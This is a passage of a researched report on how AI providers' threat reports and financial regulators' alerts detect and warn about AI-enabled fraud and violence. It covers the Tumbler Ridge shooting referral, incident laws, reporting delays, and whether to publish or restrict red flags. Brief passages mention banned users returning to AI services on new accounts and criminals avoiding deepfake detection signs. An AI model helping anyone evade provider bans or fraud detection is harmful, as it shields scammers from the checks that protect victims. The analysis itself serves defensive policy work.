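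Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical misuse. Of the seven cases in OpenAI's February report, two are scams and four are influence operations, in which people secretly try to sway public opinion. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) and October report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, are also about influence operations. Because OpenAI chose what to publish, its reports don't show how common scams are on ChatGPT.

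Totals can't be compared between companies either, because each counts different things. Anthropic gives numbers of personas, messages and people for the dating apps. OpenAI describes groups of accounts and repeats the scammers' estimates of how many people they reached. Even one company's figures are hard to compare over time, because the number of AI cases it publishes depends on how many findings it decides to write up as well as on the amount of crime. A count of SARs with a key term also reflects more than the amount of crime.

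Threat reports can also contain errors that a standard form might catch. OpenAI valued one demand for 20.5 million rupiah at $12,000, about ten times its worth at the exchange rate of the time. The amount in a suspicious activity report (SAR) normally comes from the bank's own records.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

Providers are quicker to involve the police when they fear violence, but that also depends on their own judgement. In June 2025 OpenAI banned an 18-year-old's ChatGPT account without telling the police. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that, police allege, she killed eight people and injured about 25 in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge in February 2026 before taking her own life.

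Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. She wrote that automated systems had detected the account and that human reviewers had considered referring it to the police, but found no "credible and imminent planning", the threshold at the time (O'Leary, 2026). *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* reports that the systems had flagged the conversations several times and that employees had debated a referral (Owen and Hayes, 2026).

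After the shooting, when the suspect's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account despite the ban. Its system for catching returning offenders had missed the account, which OpenAI then gave to the police.

O'Leary's letter set out several changes:

- OpenAI had relaxed its criteria, so that a referral no longer requires a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack.
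- Mental health and behavioural experts now help to assess difficult cases.
- OpenAI would set up direct contacts with Canadian police.
- It would improve its detection of banned users who return, and periodically review the thresholds its software uses.

O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025 to the police. She dated the work on the criteria to "several months ago". Global News asked OpenAI exactly when the criteria had changed but got no answer. If they changed before the shooting, reviewing accounts already banned for violence might have brought this one to the police in time. Banks can do a similar review when an alert gives them a reason to reopen old files.

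*Our commitment to community safety* describes OpenAI's current procedure. Staff escalate signs of serious real-world harm for deeper investigation under structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police when conversations show an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others. A fraudster's chats would rarely meet that test. OpenAI may still pass on what it knows about a scam, as it did with the Cambodian network, but it has not published a comparable threshold for fraud.

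After Canada's AI minister met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talks reportedly covered procedures for Canadian experts to help decide which flagged chats the police should see, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-law clinic. On 10 June the government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. According to DLA Piper (2026), it would create a Digital Safety Commission and impose new duties on chatbot companies. The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026) reports that the companies would need crisis protocols for cases of self-harm, suicide or violence.

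The commission could issue guidance on when companies should contact the police (GALA, *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*), so the regulator may set the threshold later. In September, after media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the shooter, British Columbia's attorney general asked for a change to the Criminal Code to make AI accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant the existing bill or a new one (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

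Police can also ask the provider for data. Under a policy in force since January 2026, OpenAI (2025) discloses user data only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. In the second half of 2025 it received 309 government requests, and disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 requests for content but only one of ten emergency requests. It received 794 government requests in the first half of 2026. These figures don't measure how often OpenAI contacted the police on its own initiative.

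### The case for and against a lower threshold

Supporters of a lower threshold can point out that the provider may be the only one to see the warning. People planning an attack don't necessarily tell a chatbot when or where it will happen. The police may also have information that makes a weak signal much stronger, such as earlier calls to the same house or a registered gun. CIPPIC argues that rules restricting young people's access to chatbots don't settle what a company must do when it detects alarming behaviour by a user of any age.

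Opponents worry about privacy. Under Bill C-34, penalties could reach 3 percent of a company's gross global revenue. An opinion article in the Epoch Times argues that vague duties backed by such penalties would push companies to monitor more chats and send more of them to the police. Takáts's model of crying wolf similarly predicts that banks will report more when they fear fines. People in distress might also stop confiding in a chatbot if they expected the police to visit them.

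False alarms make the choice harder because attackers are so rare. Suppose a country has 10 million chatbot users, ten of whom are planning an attack.

| Rule | Attackers referred | Harmless users referred | Share of referrals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 4 | 100 | 4% |
| Looser | 7 | 2,000 | 0.3% |

In this invented example, the looser rule finds three more attackers but also refers 1,900 more harmless people. Many would accept that if a referral led only to a check of police records, but it would be much harder to justify if each one sent armed officers to a teenager's home. So the right threshold depends partly on how the police respond, which the provider doesn't control. An expert who reads the whole conversation may also rule out a novelist or a gamer whom the software flagged, without missing more attackers.

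### Mandatory reports of child abuse images

US law requires AI companies to report one kind of crime. An online provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service must report it to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit organisation that passes reports to the police. Providers don't have to search for the material, but many do. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives a total of 126,597 reports for the first half of 2026, about 700 a day.

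This channel comes close to a complete loop. NCMEC gives companies the hashes of known images, so an image that one company reports can trigger a match at another. A newly generated image has no hash yet, so companies need classifiers or human reviewers to find it.

AI-related reports rose from about 67,000 in 2024 to more than a million in 2025. But NCMEC told reporters in January 2026 that the vast majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found the material while scanning data collected to train its AI models. Amazon gave no details of where the material came from, so NCMEC could not act on those reports.

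Scanning training data is worthwhile because it keeps abuse images out of the models, but it doesn't identify anyone who misused an AI tool. The 2025 total therefore has the same weakness as the FBI's count of complaints that mention AI, because one label covers very different events. To measure misuse, NCMEC would need separate counts of images found in training data, existing images that users upload, and attempts to generate new ones. OpenAI's total alone doesn't indicate how many of its reports belong to each group.

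### Laws on AI incidents

California, New York and the European Union require developers of the most capable AI models to report certain incidents. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "critical safety incident", such as a catastrophe involving the model, or deaths or injuries after thieves steal it or its developer loses control | Much the same as in California | A "serious incident", including a death, serious harm to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
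| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or the police or another authority in the 24-hour cases | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
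| Ordinary AI-enabled fraud | No | No | Unlikely |

California counts an incident as a catastrophe only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Losses in the AI-related complaints the FBI received in 2025 totaled $893 million, so a single fraud that caused all of them would still fall short. The model must also have been involved in a particular way, such as helping to make a biological weapon or committing theft without meaningful human supervision. An enormous scam run by an autonomous AI agent could qualify, but a scam in which a person used a chatbot to write messages would not, however much was stolen.

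The Tumbler Ridge shooting, which left eight people dead and about 25 injured, would not have met California's threshold either. The EU sets no minimum number of deaths, so a similar attack there might count if the model had directly or indirectly led to it. A large fraud might count as serious harm to property. But the provider would first have to learn of the loss and connect it to a particular user, and OpenAI could not verify victims' losses in the scam cases it published.

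## Delay between a crime and the alert about it

The new AI laws set reporting deadlines of 24 hours to 15 days, but these limit only one part of the delay between a crime and an alert. Somebody first has to notice the crime. After the report arrives, analysts have to compare it with others and officials must approve the text of the alert. The firms that receive the alert then need time to act on it. For US banks, filing the report is one of the shorter steps.

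### Where the time goes

Software that stops a payment detects the crime in seconds, but detection can also take months. The Record reported that most victims in FinCEN's study of cryptocurrency scams realised what had happened only when the scammers demanded a fee to return their money.

The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) analysed more than 2,100 leaked SARs and found a median of 166 days between a transaction and the bank's report about it. Some banks filed only after a news story or court case had drawn attention to a customer. The sample is a weak guide to today's frauds, because it holds less than 0.02 percent of the SARs filed from 2011 to 2017, and some of the documents came from congressional investigations into Russian interference in the 2016 election.

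A bank has 30 days to file a report, or 60 if it had no suspect when it detected the facts, according to the federal rule in eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*. Official guidance in BankersOnline's *Date of "Initial Detection" and the 30-Day SAR Clock* explains that the clock starts when the bank concludes that it has reason to suspect a crime, so the weeks it spends reviewing an odd-looking account don't count. Even if the bank behind the median report in the leak used all 60 days, at least 106 days passed before its clock started.

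FinCEN doesn't publish how long it spends on analysis or on clearance, the approval of a text by the officials and agencies concerned. Its trend analyses give an estimate of the two together, because most of their titles state the period they cover. The table uses the dates in FinCEN's list of these studies, *Financial Trend Analyses*, and adds the cryptocurrency study of September 2026.

| Subject | Data end | Published | Gap in months |
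|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware, first half of 2021 | June 2021 | October 2021 | 3.5 |
| Chinese money laundering networks | December 2024 | August 2025 | 8 |
| Cryptocurrency investment scams | December 2025 | September 2026 | 8 |
| Exploitation of elderly people | June 2023 | April 2024 | 10 |
| Ransomware, second half of 2021 | December 2021 | November 2022 | 10 |
| Ransomware, 2022 to 2024 | December 2024 | December 2025 | 11 |
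| Mail theft | August 2023 | September 2024 | 12 |
| Email fraud in property sales | December 2021 | March 2023 | 15 |
| Identity-related crime | December 2021 | January 2024 | 24 |
| Cryptocurrency in child exploitation and human trafficking | December 2021 | February 2024 | 25 |

The median delay is between 10 and 11 months. Checking the data takes part of that time. For *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), FinCEN staff reviewed 7,395 reports to remove duplicates, errors and false positives. But FinCEN can work faster on an urgent subject, and it published a study of Russian oligarchs' 2022 finances before the end of that year.

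An alert can come out even faster, because it doesn't require counting cases. On 16 July 2020, FinCEN warned financial institutions about a cryptocurrency scam that used Twitter accounts hijacked the day before. The scam was public, so nobody had to piece it together from reports.

Delay can also distort yearly totals. FinCEN's latest ransomware study dates each attack by when it happened, which is more informative than the filing date it used before. But the study includes only reports filed by 1 February 2025, so it misses any attack from late December 2024 that a bank took 60 days to report. The number of attacks fell from 1,512 in 2023 to 1,476 in 2024, and 36 missing attacks would cancel that fall. Total payments fell from about $1.1 billion to $734 million, which late reports probably can't explain.

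The last part of the delay is the time firms need to put an alert to use. Some firms act quickly. In October 2023, within two months of the alert on cryptocurrency scams, they filed 590 reports carrying its code. In the first six months of the mail-theft code, 841 institutions used it. That is only about 6 percent of the number FinCEN contacts in its searches for named suspects, though many of the others may have had no mail theft to report. Retraining staff and adjusting monitoring software are harder than adding a code to a form, and FinCEN publishes no figures on how long banks take to do them.

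### Deepfakes and cryptocurrency scams

Reports of suspected deepfakes began to rise in 2023, so the alert of 13 November 2024 came 10 to 22 months later.

Other bodies had already described parts of the problem, and FinCEN's alert cites them in its footnotes. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects US consumers, warned on 20 March 2023 that scammers were using AI to impersonate relatives in family emergency schemes. A bank that relied only on FinCEN's alerts would have read about this almost 20 months later. The National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA published guidance on deepfake threats to organisations in September 2023, and CNN reported the $25 million video-call fraud in February 2024. FinCEN's alert added evidence about forged identity documents from banks' own reports, which took time to accumulate.

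In the cryptocurrency case, the long delay came after the alert. FinCEN published its analysis of the resulting reports almost exactly three years later. The data ended eight months before publication, and a report filed halfway through the period the data covered was 22 months old by the time banks could learn from it.

FinCEN analysed 33,904 reports. If institutions kept filing at the December 2025 rate of 2,482 a month, they sent in about 20,000 more while FinCEN was finishing the study. Banks had the 2023 alert throughout, but not the more detailed findings, such as how victims emptied their savings and then borrowed. If that pattern was already visible in the first year's reports, a shorter study in late 2024 could have described it almost two years sooner.

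### What a delay costs

A simple model helps to show when such delays matter. It is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Assume that a scheme does the most harm when it is new and that the harm then fades at a steady rate, with an average life of *T* months. If an alert takes effect after *D* months, the share of the total harm still to come is

*e*^(−*D*/*T*),

where *e* is about 2.718. The alert can't affect the rest, because it has already happened. The table compares a delay of four days, which is how long a Treasury office took to pass one warning to the financial sector in January 2025, with delays of one month and 18 months.

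| Average life of the scheme | Harm still to come after 4 days | After 1 month | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 88% | 37% | Almost none |
| 6 months | 98% | 85% | 5% |
| 36 months | Over 99% | 97% | 61% |

An 18-month delay makes an alert almost useless against a scheme that lasts six months, but if the scheme lasts three years, the alert can still prevent most of the harm. An agency can therefore judge whether it is too slow only by comparing its delay with how long the scheme lasts.

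The model can also be used to compare a quick alert with a better one. Suppose FinCEN could publish an alert after one month that stops 10 percent of the remaining harm, or one after eight months that stops 15 percent. Against a scheme with an average life of six months, the early alert prevents 8.5 percent of all the harm and the later one only 4 percent. Against a scheme with an average life of 36 months, the early alert prevents 9.7 percent and the later one 12 percent, so waiting is better. FinCEN could avoid the choice by publishing early and adding detail later, as long as the second document doesn't take three years.

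Real schemes often grow before they fade. While harm is still rising, less of the total has already happened than the model implies, so a late alert is more useful. The model also leaves out criminals who change their method because of the alert.

### How long AI-enabled methods last

There seems to be no published estimate of *T* for AI-enabled crime, but several records give hints.

Scam calls that use a clone of a relative's voice have persisted for years. The Federal Trade Commission described them in March 2023, and victims were still reporting them to the FBI in 2025. FinCEN still refers banks to its 2023 and 2024 alerts, but this is weaker evidence that the crimes they describe have continued, because an agency can keep referring to an old alert after the crime has faded.

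Ransomware doesn't depend on AI, but FinCEN's records on it show that a crime can continue after particular tools fall out of use. Banks' reports named 267 ransomware variants between 2022 and 2024, and ten of them accounted for about $1.5 billion of the $2.1 billion in payments. US authorities disrupted the group behind ALPHV/BlackCat, the variant with the highest total, in December 2023, and US and British authorities disrupted LockBit two months later. Of the payments, 97 percent were in Bitcoin, which FinCEN had already named as the most common currency for ransoms in 2021. A 2021 warning about Bitcoin payments would still have applied in 2024, though a warning about one variant could go out of date once the group using it was disrupted.

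Some red flags for AI-enabled crime probably also lose their value faster than others. Detectors do much worse on new generators, so the visible flaws of one generator may be a useful sign for only a few months. A new account that sends money out as fast as it comes in looks suspicious whichever tool made the customer's driver's licence. If a red flag about image flaws has an average life of six months and one about account activity has an average life of 36 months, an 18-month delay means the first loses 95 percent of its value and the second loses 39 percent.

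### Faster loops and what they give up

FinCEN's Rapid Response Program, which began in 2015, tries to stop the money before anyone has written a typology. FinCEN (2026) set out the steps in April:

1. The victim or the victim's bank files a complaint with the FBI's complaint centre or the Secret Service, giving both accounts, the date, the amount and a summary of the fraud.
2. Investigators review the complaint and refer it to FinCEN.
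3. FinCEN contacts the FIU of the country that received the money and encourages the authorities there to stop the payment and send it back.

Victims have the best chance of recovering their money if they file a complaint within 72 hours of the transfer. Of the $362.6 million reported in fiscal year 2025, foreign partners froze $182.2 million, and victims got back $95.5 million, or about 26 cents for each dollar reported. They may recover more of the frozen money later.

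The programme acts quickly but covers few cases. It deals only with money sent abroad, so the grandfather's $9,000 would not qualify if the caller used a US account. In fiscal year 2025 it took 392 referrals, which averaged about $925,000 each, while the average loss per complaint to the FBI in 2025 was roughly $20,000. According to FinCEN's annual review, business email compromise accounted for half of the frozen money and investment fraud for $39.9 million, compared with $8 billion in investment fraud losses reported to the FBI in 2025. Someone who discovers a scam only when asked for a fee to get the money back is probably long past the 72 hours.

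The programme can also speed up the slower loop. FinCEN invites banks to add details such as the fraudster's fake names, the apps used and the hashes of any images or videos received. It uses the data to look for trends. If two victims received the same deepfake video, the hashes would match and connect their cases, as long as no app had compressed the file.

In April 2024, Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), launched COSMIC, a platform on which six banks share information directly with each other about customers who show signs of financial crime. MAS credits it with helping banks identify suspicious networks, file more reports and close a significant number of accounts, according to Singapore Polytechnic's *Singapore Expands Financial Crime Information-Sharing Network* (2026). Those results don't establish how often the banks' suspicions were right.

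COSMIC covers few firms and few crimes. It began with shell company misuse, trade-based money laundering and the financing of weapons proliferation, so it was not designed for a fraud on a pensioner. Sharing in the first phase is voluntary, and the law includes safeguards for legitimate customers, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Financial Services and Markets (Amendment) Act 2023 establishing platform to facilitate sharing*. Even a fast channel can take years to build. MAS had aimed to launch COSMIC in the first half of 2023, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed digital platform for FIs to share information*, and expanding it to more banks and more kinds of crime will take another two years.

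Singapore's police work with banks to find individuals who may not yet know they are scam victims. In one joint operation they sent more than 3,300 text messages to over 2,700 customers and averted more than S$46 million in potential losses, according to CNA's *Over S$46 million in potential scam losses averted in joint operation* (2026). That is about S$17,000 per customer, based on an estimate of what they would otherwise have lost. The approach accepts some false alarms, but an unnecessary text message does little harm.

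A false alarm does much more harm when it blocks an account. In September 2026 Singapore passed a law that lets police order banks and phone companies to share information and disable scam accounts. Members of Parliament worried that innocent people's accounts could be suspended, according to CNA's *Police get powers to order banks, telcos to share info* (2026). MAS also plans an AI system to detect scams across all the banks, but the study to design it starts only in early 2027, according to Zaidi's *Singapore working towards industry-wide AI system to detect scams across banks* (2026).

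Britain's Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce, founded in 2015, brings vetted staff from large banks together with investigators at the National Crime Agency. The investigators can discuss a live case, and the banks can search their records without waiting for a published description of the method. The group also writes alerts for the rest of the industry. Its speed depends on keeping its membership small and trusted, so smaller banks get the information later and in less detail.

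Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre, which the consumer regulator opened in July 2023, comes closest to covering the cloned-voice call because it works with phone companies and online platforms as well as banks. It takes reports directly from the public and sets up temporary teams, called fusion cells, that each work on one kind of scam. Victims' reports are often incomplete or mistaken, so the centre's information is less certain, and a team working on investment scams isn't working on anything else. Reported scam losses in Australia fell in 2023 and again in 2024, but banks and phone companies were strengthening their own defences over the same period, so it is unclear how much of the fall the centre caused.

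### Compared with the pace of AI

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, found that this length had doubled about every 131 days (4.3 months) since 2023. By November METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

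At that pace, the tasks models can handle would become about 20 percent longer over a bank's 30-day filing period, nearly five times as long over the eight months between the end of the cryptocurrency data and the study's publication, and 32 times as long over 18 months.

METR's tasks are mostly software work, so these figures don't mean scams become 32 times more effective. A cloned voice that already fools most listeners has little room to improve. The change matters more for work that criminals still need people to do. The studio behind the fake dating apps hired people for video calls because Claude couldn't make them. If a 2026 alert advised platforms to treat a live video call as a sign of a real person, a better model could make that advice wrong before the next trend analysis came out.

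## How criminals adapt to published warnings

Criminals can also read an alert and change their methods, which makes the alert out of date. Adaptation is a change of method made because of a warning. Ordinary turnover is a change that would have happened without one, for example because criminals found a better tool or lost an old opportunity. Displacement is a change of victim. A gang whose forged driver's licences stop working at one bank may take them to another.

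Displacement is a reason to warn more firms, while adaptation may be a reason to warn fewer or to give less detail. Turnover means the agency has to update its alerts, but it is not a reason against publishing them.

### Deposits just under $10,000

The clearest case of adaptation is structuring, FinCEN's term for splitting a large sum of cash into smaller deposits. Criminals do this because US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, a limit anybody can look up. Structuring had become such a problem by the mid-1980s that Congress made it a crime in 1986, according to Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer's *Searching for Smurfs* (2023).

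In one case FinCEN describes, the owner of a limousine service deposited about $140,000 in cash over five months of 2007. He made about 15 deposits, all under $10,000 and all but two between $9,000 and $9,900. The court convicted him on one structuring charge and acquitted him on another.

Criminals can adapt more precisely to a reporting limit than to most red flags because the limit is an exact number. But their adaptation created a new red flag, since bank software can easily detect a run of deposits just below the limit. Splitting up deposits to avoid a report, known as structuring, is still one of the crimes that US banks most often report suspecting, according to FFIEC, the council of bank regulators that publishes the examiners' manual. FFIEC also cautions that two deposits of $9,900 in the same week may be innocent.

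Structuring takes time and money, because criminals have to recruit people to make the deposits and set up accounts for them. Ruehsen and Murphy (2024) argue in *What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash?* that criminals therefore prefer to mix illegal cash with the takings of a restaurant or concert venue. When the pandemic closed such businesses in spring 2020, reports of structuring rose. Ruehsen and Murphy's statistical tests on ten years of monthly figures dated the lasting increase to June 2020 for money services businesses and August for banks, although banks' reports had begun to climb in April.

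This looks like turnover, because the criminals had lost an opportunity and no new warning had prompted them. Ruehsen and Murphy acknowledge that banks may also have started looking harder for structuring. If FinCEN had happened to publish an alert about restaurants that March, anyone comparing the months before and after would have mistaken the whole increase for adaptation.

### Measuring adaptation

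A better test needs a comparison group that the warning did not affect. Nershi (2025), in *How strong are international standards in practice?*, found one among cryptocurrency exchanges. In 2019 the Financial Action Task Force recommended that exchanges check the identity of customers who trade at least $1,000 or €1,000. Some countries adopted that threshold, some required checks for every customer, and others had not yet acted. Nershi collected 150 million trades from 66 exchanges in 12 countries over two months of 2020 and looked for an unusual number of trades just under the threshold.

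An earlier draft, Nershi's *How Strong Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations in Practice?* (2020), sets out the method:

1. Sort the trades between $750 and $1,250 into steps of $10.
2. Leave out the trades between $900 and $1,000, and fit a smooth curve to the rest.
3. Use the curve to predict how many trades would fall in the gap if nobody cared about the limit, and compare the prediction with the actual number.

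In the draft, nearly six times as many Bitcoin trades in dollars fell just under the limit as the curve predicted. Nershi ran the same test at $700 and $1,300, where no rule applied, and found no significant excess. The final version reports no such bunching at exchanges that had to check every customer or in countries that had not yet adopted the standard.

The British Virgin Islands provide the best evidence that the limit caused the behaviour. After exchanges there introduced it, a larger share of their trades were $10 and $50 below $1,000, while there was no such change at unregulated exchanges. Some of these customers may simply have wanted privacy, but Nershi doubts that many honest people would go to the trouble of avoiding an identity check that is quick and only has to be passed once.

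Banks also set confidential limits above which their software refers a transaction to staff. Jensen and colleagues looked for transactions bunched just under the limits at Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients. They found no bunching in two sets of about 50,000 and 250,000 transactions, most of them from 2019. The pattern of transactions also did not change when the bank moved its limit.

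Simulations by Jensen and colleagues suggest that the test could have missed a few customers with inside information. It always detected structuring when criminals split 0.5 percent of transactions, but it often failed at 0.1 percent. Bank employees have helped launderers in other cases, and an employee could leak a limit. Still, the two studies together suggest that customers adapt to a limit they know and that a bank can keep its own limits secret, at least for a while.

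### Ranking red flags by cost

Criminals will give up a habit sooner if it is easy to replace. David Bianco applied this idea to network defence in *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013), which ranks the things defenders can detect by how much trouble blocking them causes an attacker.

| What defenders detect and block | What the attacker has to do next |
|---|---|
| The hash of a malicious file | Change any part of the file, however small |
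| An internet address | Switch to another, with very little effort |
| A domain name | Register, pay for and host a new one, which may take a day or two to work everywhere |
| Traces that a tool leaves on a network or computer | Work out what gave the tool away and alter it |
| The tool itself | Find or build another and learn to use it |
| The method | Learn a new way of attacking, or give up |

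MITRE, which publishes the ATT&CK catalogue, has since used this idea to develop a method for writing detection rules (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024, *Summiting the Pyramid*).

A similar ranking works for the signs in FinCEN's deepfake alert. The order in the next table is a judgement, because there seem to be no measurements of how hard each sign is for a criminal to avoid.

| Sign in the deepfake alert | How a criminal could avoid it | Likely cost |
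|---|---|---|
| The photo matches an online gallery of AI-generated faces | Generate a new face | Minutes |
| The photo has visible flaws | Try again, or use a newer model | Minutes |
| Detection software flags the photo, video or text | Run the fakes through similar software and submit only those that pass | Low, since some detectors are free |
| Location or device data do not fit the documents | Disguise the connection and the device | Low to moderate |
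| The customer dodges a live video check | Use software that can answer live questions, or hire a person | Moderate, and falling |
| A new account makes rapid transactions | Leave the account to age and move money slowly | High |
| Money leaves at once by routes that are hard to reverse | Leave the money where the bank can still freeze it | Highest |

FinCEN listed the last sign separately from the alert's nine red flags, as a reason to look more closely at an account, alongside others such as international transfers and payments to offshore exchanges and gambling sites. It may stay useful longer than any other item in the alert.

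Suppose a bank has a 10 percent chance each day of discovering a fraud and freezing the money. A criminal who withdraws the grandfather's $9,000 after one day keeps $8,100 on average. If he waits a week so that the withdrawal looks normal, he keeps about $4,300. Hiding this sign costs him nearly half his expected takings, whereas a new face costs him almost nothing.

A criminal could instead recruit people with genuine documents to open the accounts, which would defeat every photo check. But he would have to pay them, as in structuring, and any of them might talk to the police. He would still have to move the money out quickly.

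Signs that are easy to check are worth checking while they last, because careless offenders keep making old mistakes. But publishing a flaw in one generator's images may shorten the already brief period in which it helps detection, so in the decay model a late alert prevents even less. FinCEN expected some adaptation when it wrote the alert, and warned that criminals with deepfake identities may try to avoid live checks and that users of open-source AI tools can alter the code and potentially get around its controls.

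The wording of a red flag also affects how easily criminals can adapt to it. FinCEN mentioned "rapid transactions" without saying how many or how fast, so each bank can set its own confidential limit. A criminal who reads the alert knows roughly what to avoid but can't keep transactions just below a known limit, as the cryptocurrency traders did.

Firms that receive a warning don't always focus on the signs that are hardest for criminals to change. In February 2013 the security firm Mandiant published a detailed report on a hacking group that it linked to the Chinese army. Bianco saw people discuss the report's domain names, which the group could replace in days, much more than its technical details on over 40 of the group's tools. Banks could make the same mistake with the deepfake alert if they bought detection software without changing their checks on fast withdrawals.

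### Users who return after a ban

Recent evidence from AI services is mostly about bans, which give criminals a stronger reason to adapt than published warnings do. Anthropic's ban on a covert access platform in May 2026 prompted the platform's operator to find another way in. OpenAI missed a second account that the Tumbler Ridge suspect used despite her ban, so providers probably catch only some of the users who return.

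It is much less clear whether offenders change their methods after a provider publishes a threat report. Most of the identifiers that Anthropic published for the fake dating apps would be easy to replace. The studio would find it harder to do without app stores, payment processing and the real people who made its video calls.

A provider could measure the effect of publicity by publishing one of two similar methods it has detected and withholding the other for a few months. If users abandoned only the published method, publicity would be the likely cause. The provider would have to keep blocking both methods during the test, and it would miss users who moved to a competitor.

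### The case for restricted alerts

An agency that fears adaptation can send an alert to selected firms only. The case for doing so depends on four premises:

- Criminals read public alerts.
- The alerts tell them something they don't already know.
- They can use it to change their methods cheaply.
- A restricted alert stays secret and still reaches the firms that could stop the crime.

Some criminals follow official publications. The cryptocurrency traders knew the limit was $1,000, and in 2024 scammers knew enough about FinCEN's alerts to forge one. Nobody seems to know how many other criminals read these publications.

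Criminals are more likely to learn something new from the red flags in FinCEN's alert than from its descriptions of fraud methods. The criminals who submitted forged licences already knew the method, since the alert drew on banks' reports of what they had done. Others could have read about voice cloning and deepfake fraud in the earlier warnings and news stories that the alert cites. But a forger may not know, for example, that bank staff search for a customer's photo online.

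The objection that publishing warnings mainly teaches criminals is much stronger for red flags than for typologies, and strongest for red flags that are easy to avoid. Even then, a forger whose applications keep failing will learn something without reading the alert.

### The case for public alerts

One argument for publishing warnings is that restricted alerts would leave out many firms. Only about 2 percent of the institutions and other filers registered with FinCEN have also signed up to share information with one another. They probably see far more than 2 percent of the crime, because large banks have more customers and more staff to handle such exchanges. But the group does not include phone companies, voice-cloning services or the customers who make the payments.

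Those left out may hear of a method only from a public alert. The evidence for this is indirect, because there seems to be no survey of how banks first learn about new methods. Hundreds of institutions used the key term from FinCEN's mail-theft alert, though some surely already knew about stolen checks. Publication also lets outsiders help. Programmers used Mandiant's 2013 report to publish free detection rules that any network operator could install.

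The case for publication also depends on criminals adapting slowly enough for all these recipients to benefit. Suppose a public alert stops 400 more attempts a month until criminals adapt after three months, preventing 1,200 in total. An alert restricted to firms that see 40 percent of attempts would stop 160 a month, so it would have to work for 1,200 ÷ 160 = 7.5 months to prevent as many. The table changes these assumptions one at a time.

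| Assumptions | Attempts a public alert prevents | Months a restricted alert must work to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals adapt to the public alert after 3 months; the chosen firms see 40% of attempts | 1,200 | 7.5 |
| The chosen firms see 80% of attempts | 1,200 | 3.75 |
| Half the attempts that the chosen firms stop succeed at other firms instead | 1,200 | 15 |
| The red flag is costly to avoid, so criminals take 12 months to adapt | 4,800 | 30 |

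The third row shows the effect of displacement, a particular weakness of restricted alerts because firms outside the group don't know what to look for. A leak would also reduce the benefit of a restricted alert, which would have prevented only 480 attempts if criminals had obtained it after three months and adapted at once.

Limiting a warning sign to selected firms makes most sense when a few firms see most of the crime and criminals could easily avoid the sign if they learned of it. A flaw in one image generator's output fits that description if banks mostly rely on a handful of companies to check identity documents. The movement of stolen money does not, because the money can pass through any bank and criminals can't easily do without fast withdrawals.

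An agency can publish the typology and the red flags that are hard for criminals to avoid, and send details such as exact limits and generator flaws only to a smaller group under a handling label. Firms in that group would get both, and everyone else would still know what the crime looks like.

### Forged alerts

Criminals can also use the authority of an alert to commit fraud. On 18 December 2024, FinCEN (2024) warned about scammers who had sent a fake "FinCEN Alert" over Telegram and other social media to people they had already cheated in cryptocurrency investments. In it, they claimed that FinCEN had frozen all accounts on the exchange and that every investor was a potential suspect. They told victims to pay a "self-certification" fee, a percentage of what they had invested, to get their money back, and claimed to be covering part of the fee themselves.

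FinCEN has no power to freeze assets and never asks the public for payment in an investigation. But a victim who can't withdraw money from a fake exchange may find it easier to believe that the government froze the money than that the exchange is fake.

Other scammers posed as FinCEN staff, with letters supposedly from its director, or charged companies a fee for an ownership filing that is free. Some registered sham firms with FinCEN as money services businesses and then sent victims to its public register as proof of official approval, although registration involves no approval. FinCEN found that these firms often shared street addresses and had no state licences, which gives banks two signs to check. It issued a new alert about the abuse of its name and asked banks to include a new key term, FIN-2024-FINCENSCAMS, in their reports.

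In the year to October 2024, the Federal Trade Commission received 1,154 fraud reports that mentioned FinCEN, with losses of more than $69 million, an average of about $60,000 each. A mention of FinCEN doesn't prove that the scammers impersonated the agency, just as a mention of AI in a complaint to the FBI doesn't prove that the criminals used it. In 2026 FinCEN was still referring banks to the December 2024 alert.

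Published alerts give forgers a model to copy, but they also help the public detect forgeries. FinCEN posts its public alerts on its website, so anyone who receives a supposed public alert can check whether it appears there. A confidential notice wouldn't be posted, so the recipient of a supposed one has to ask FinCEN whether it is genuine. FinCEN's *Recognizing Imposter Scams* invites anyone who receives a suspicious message to do so.

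## What the law lets companies and governments share

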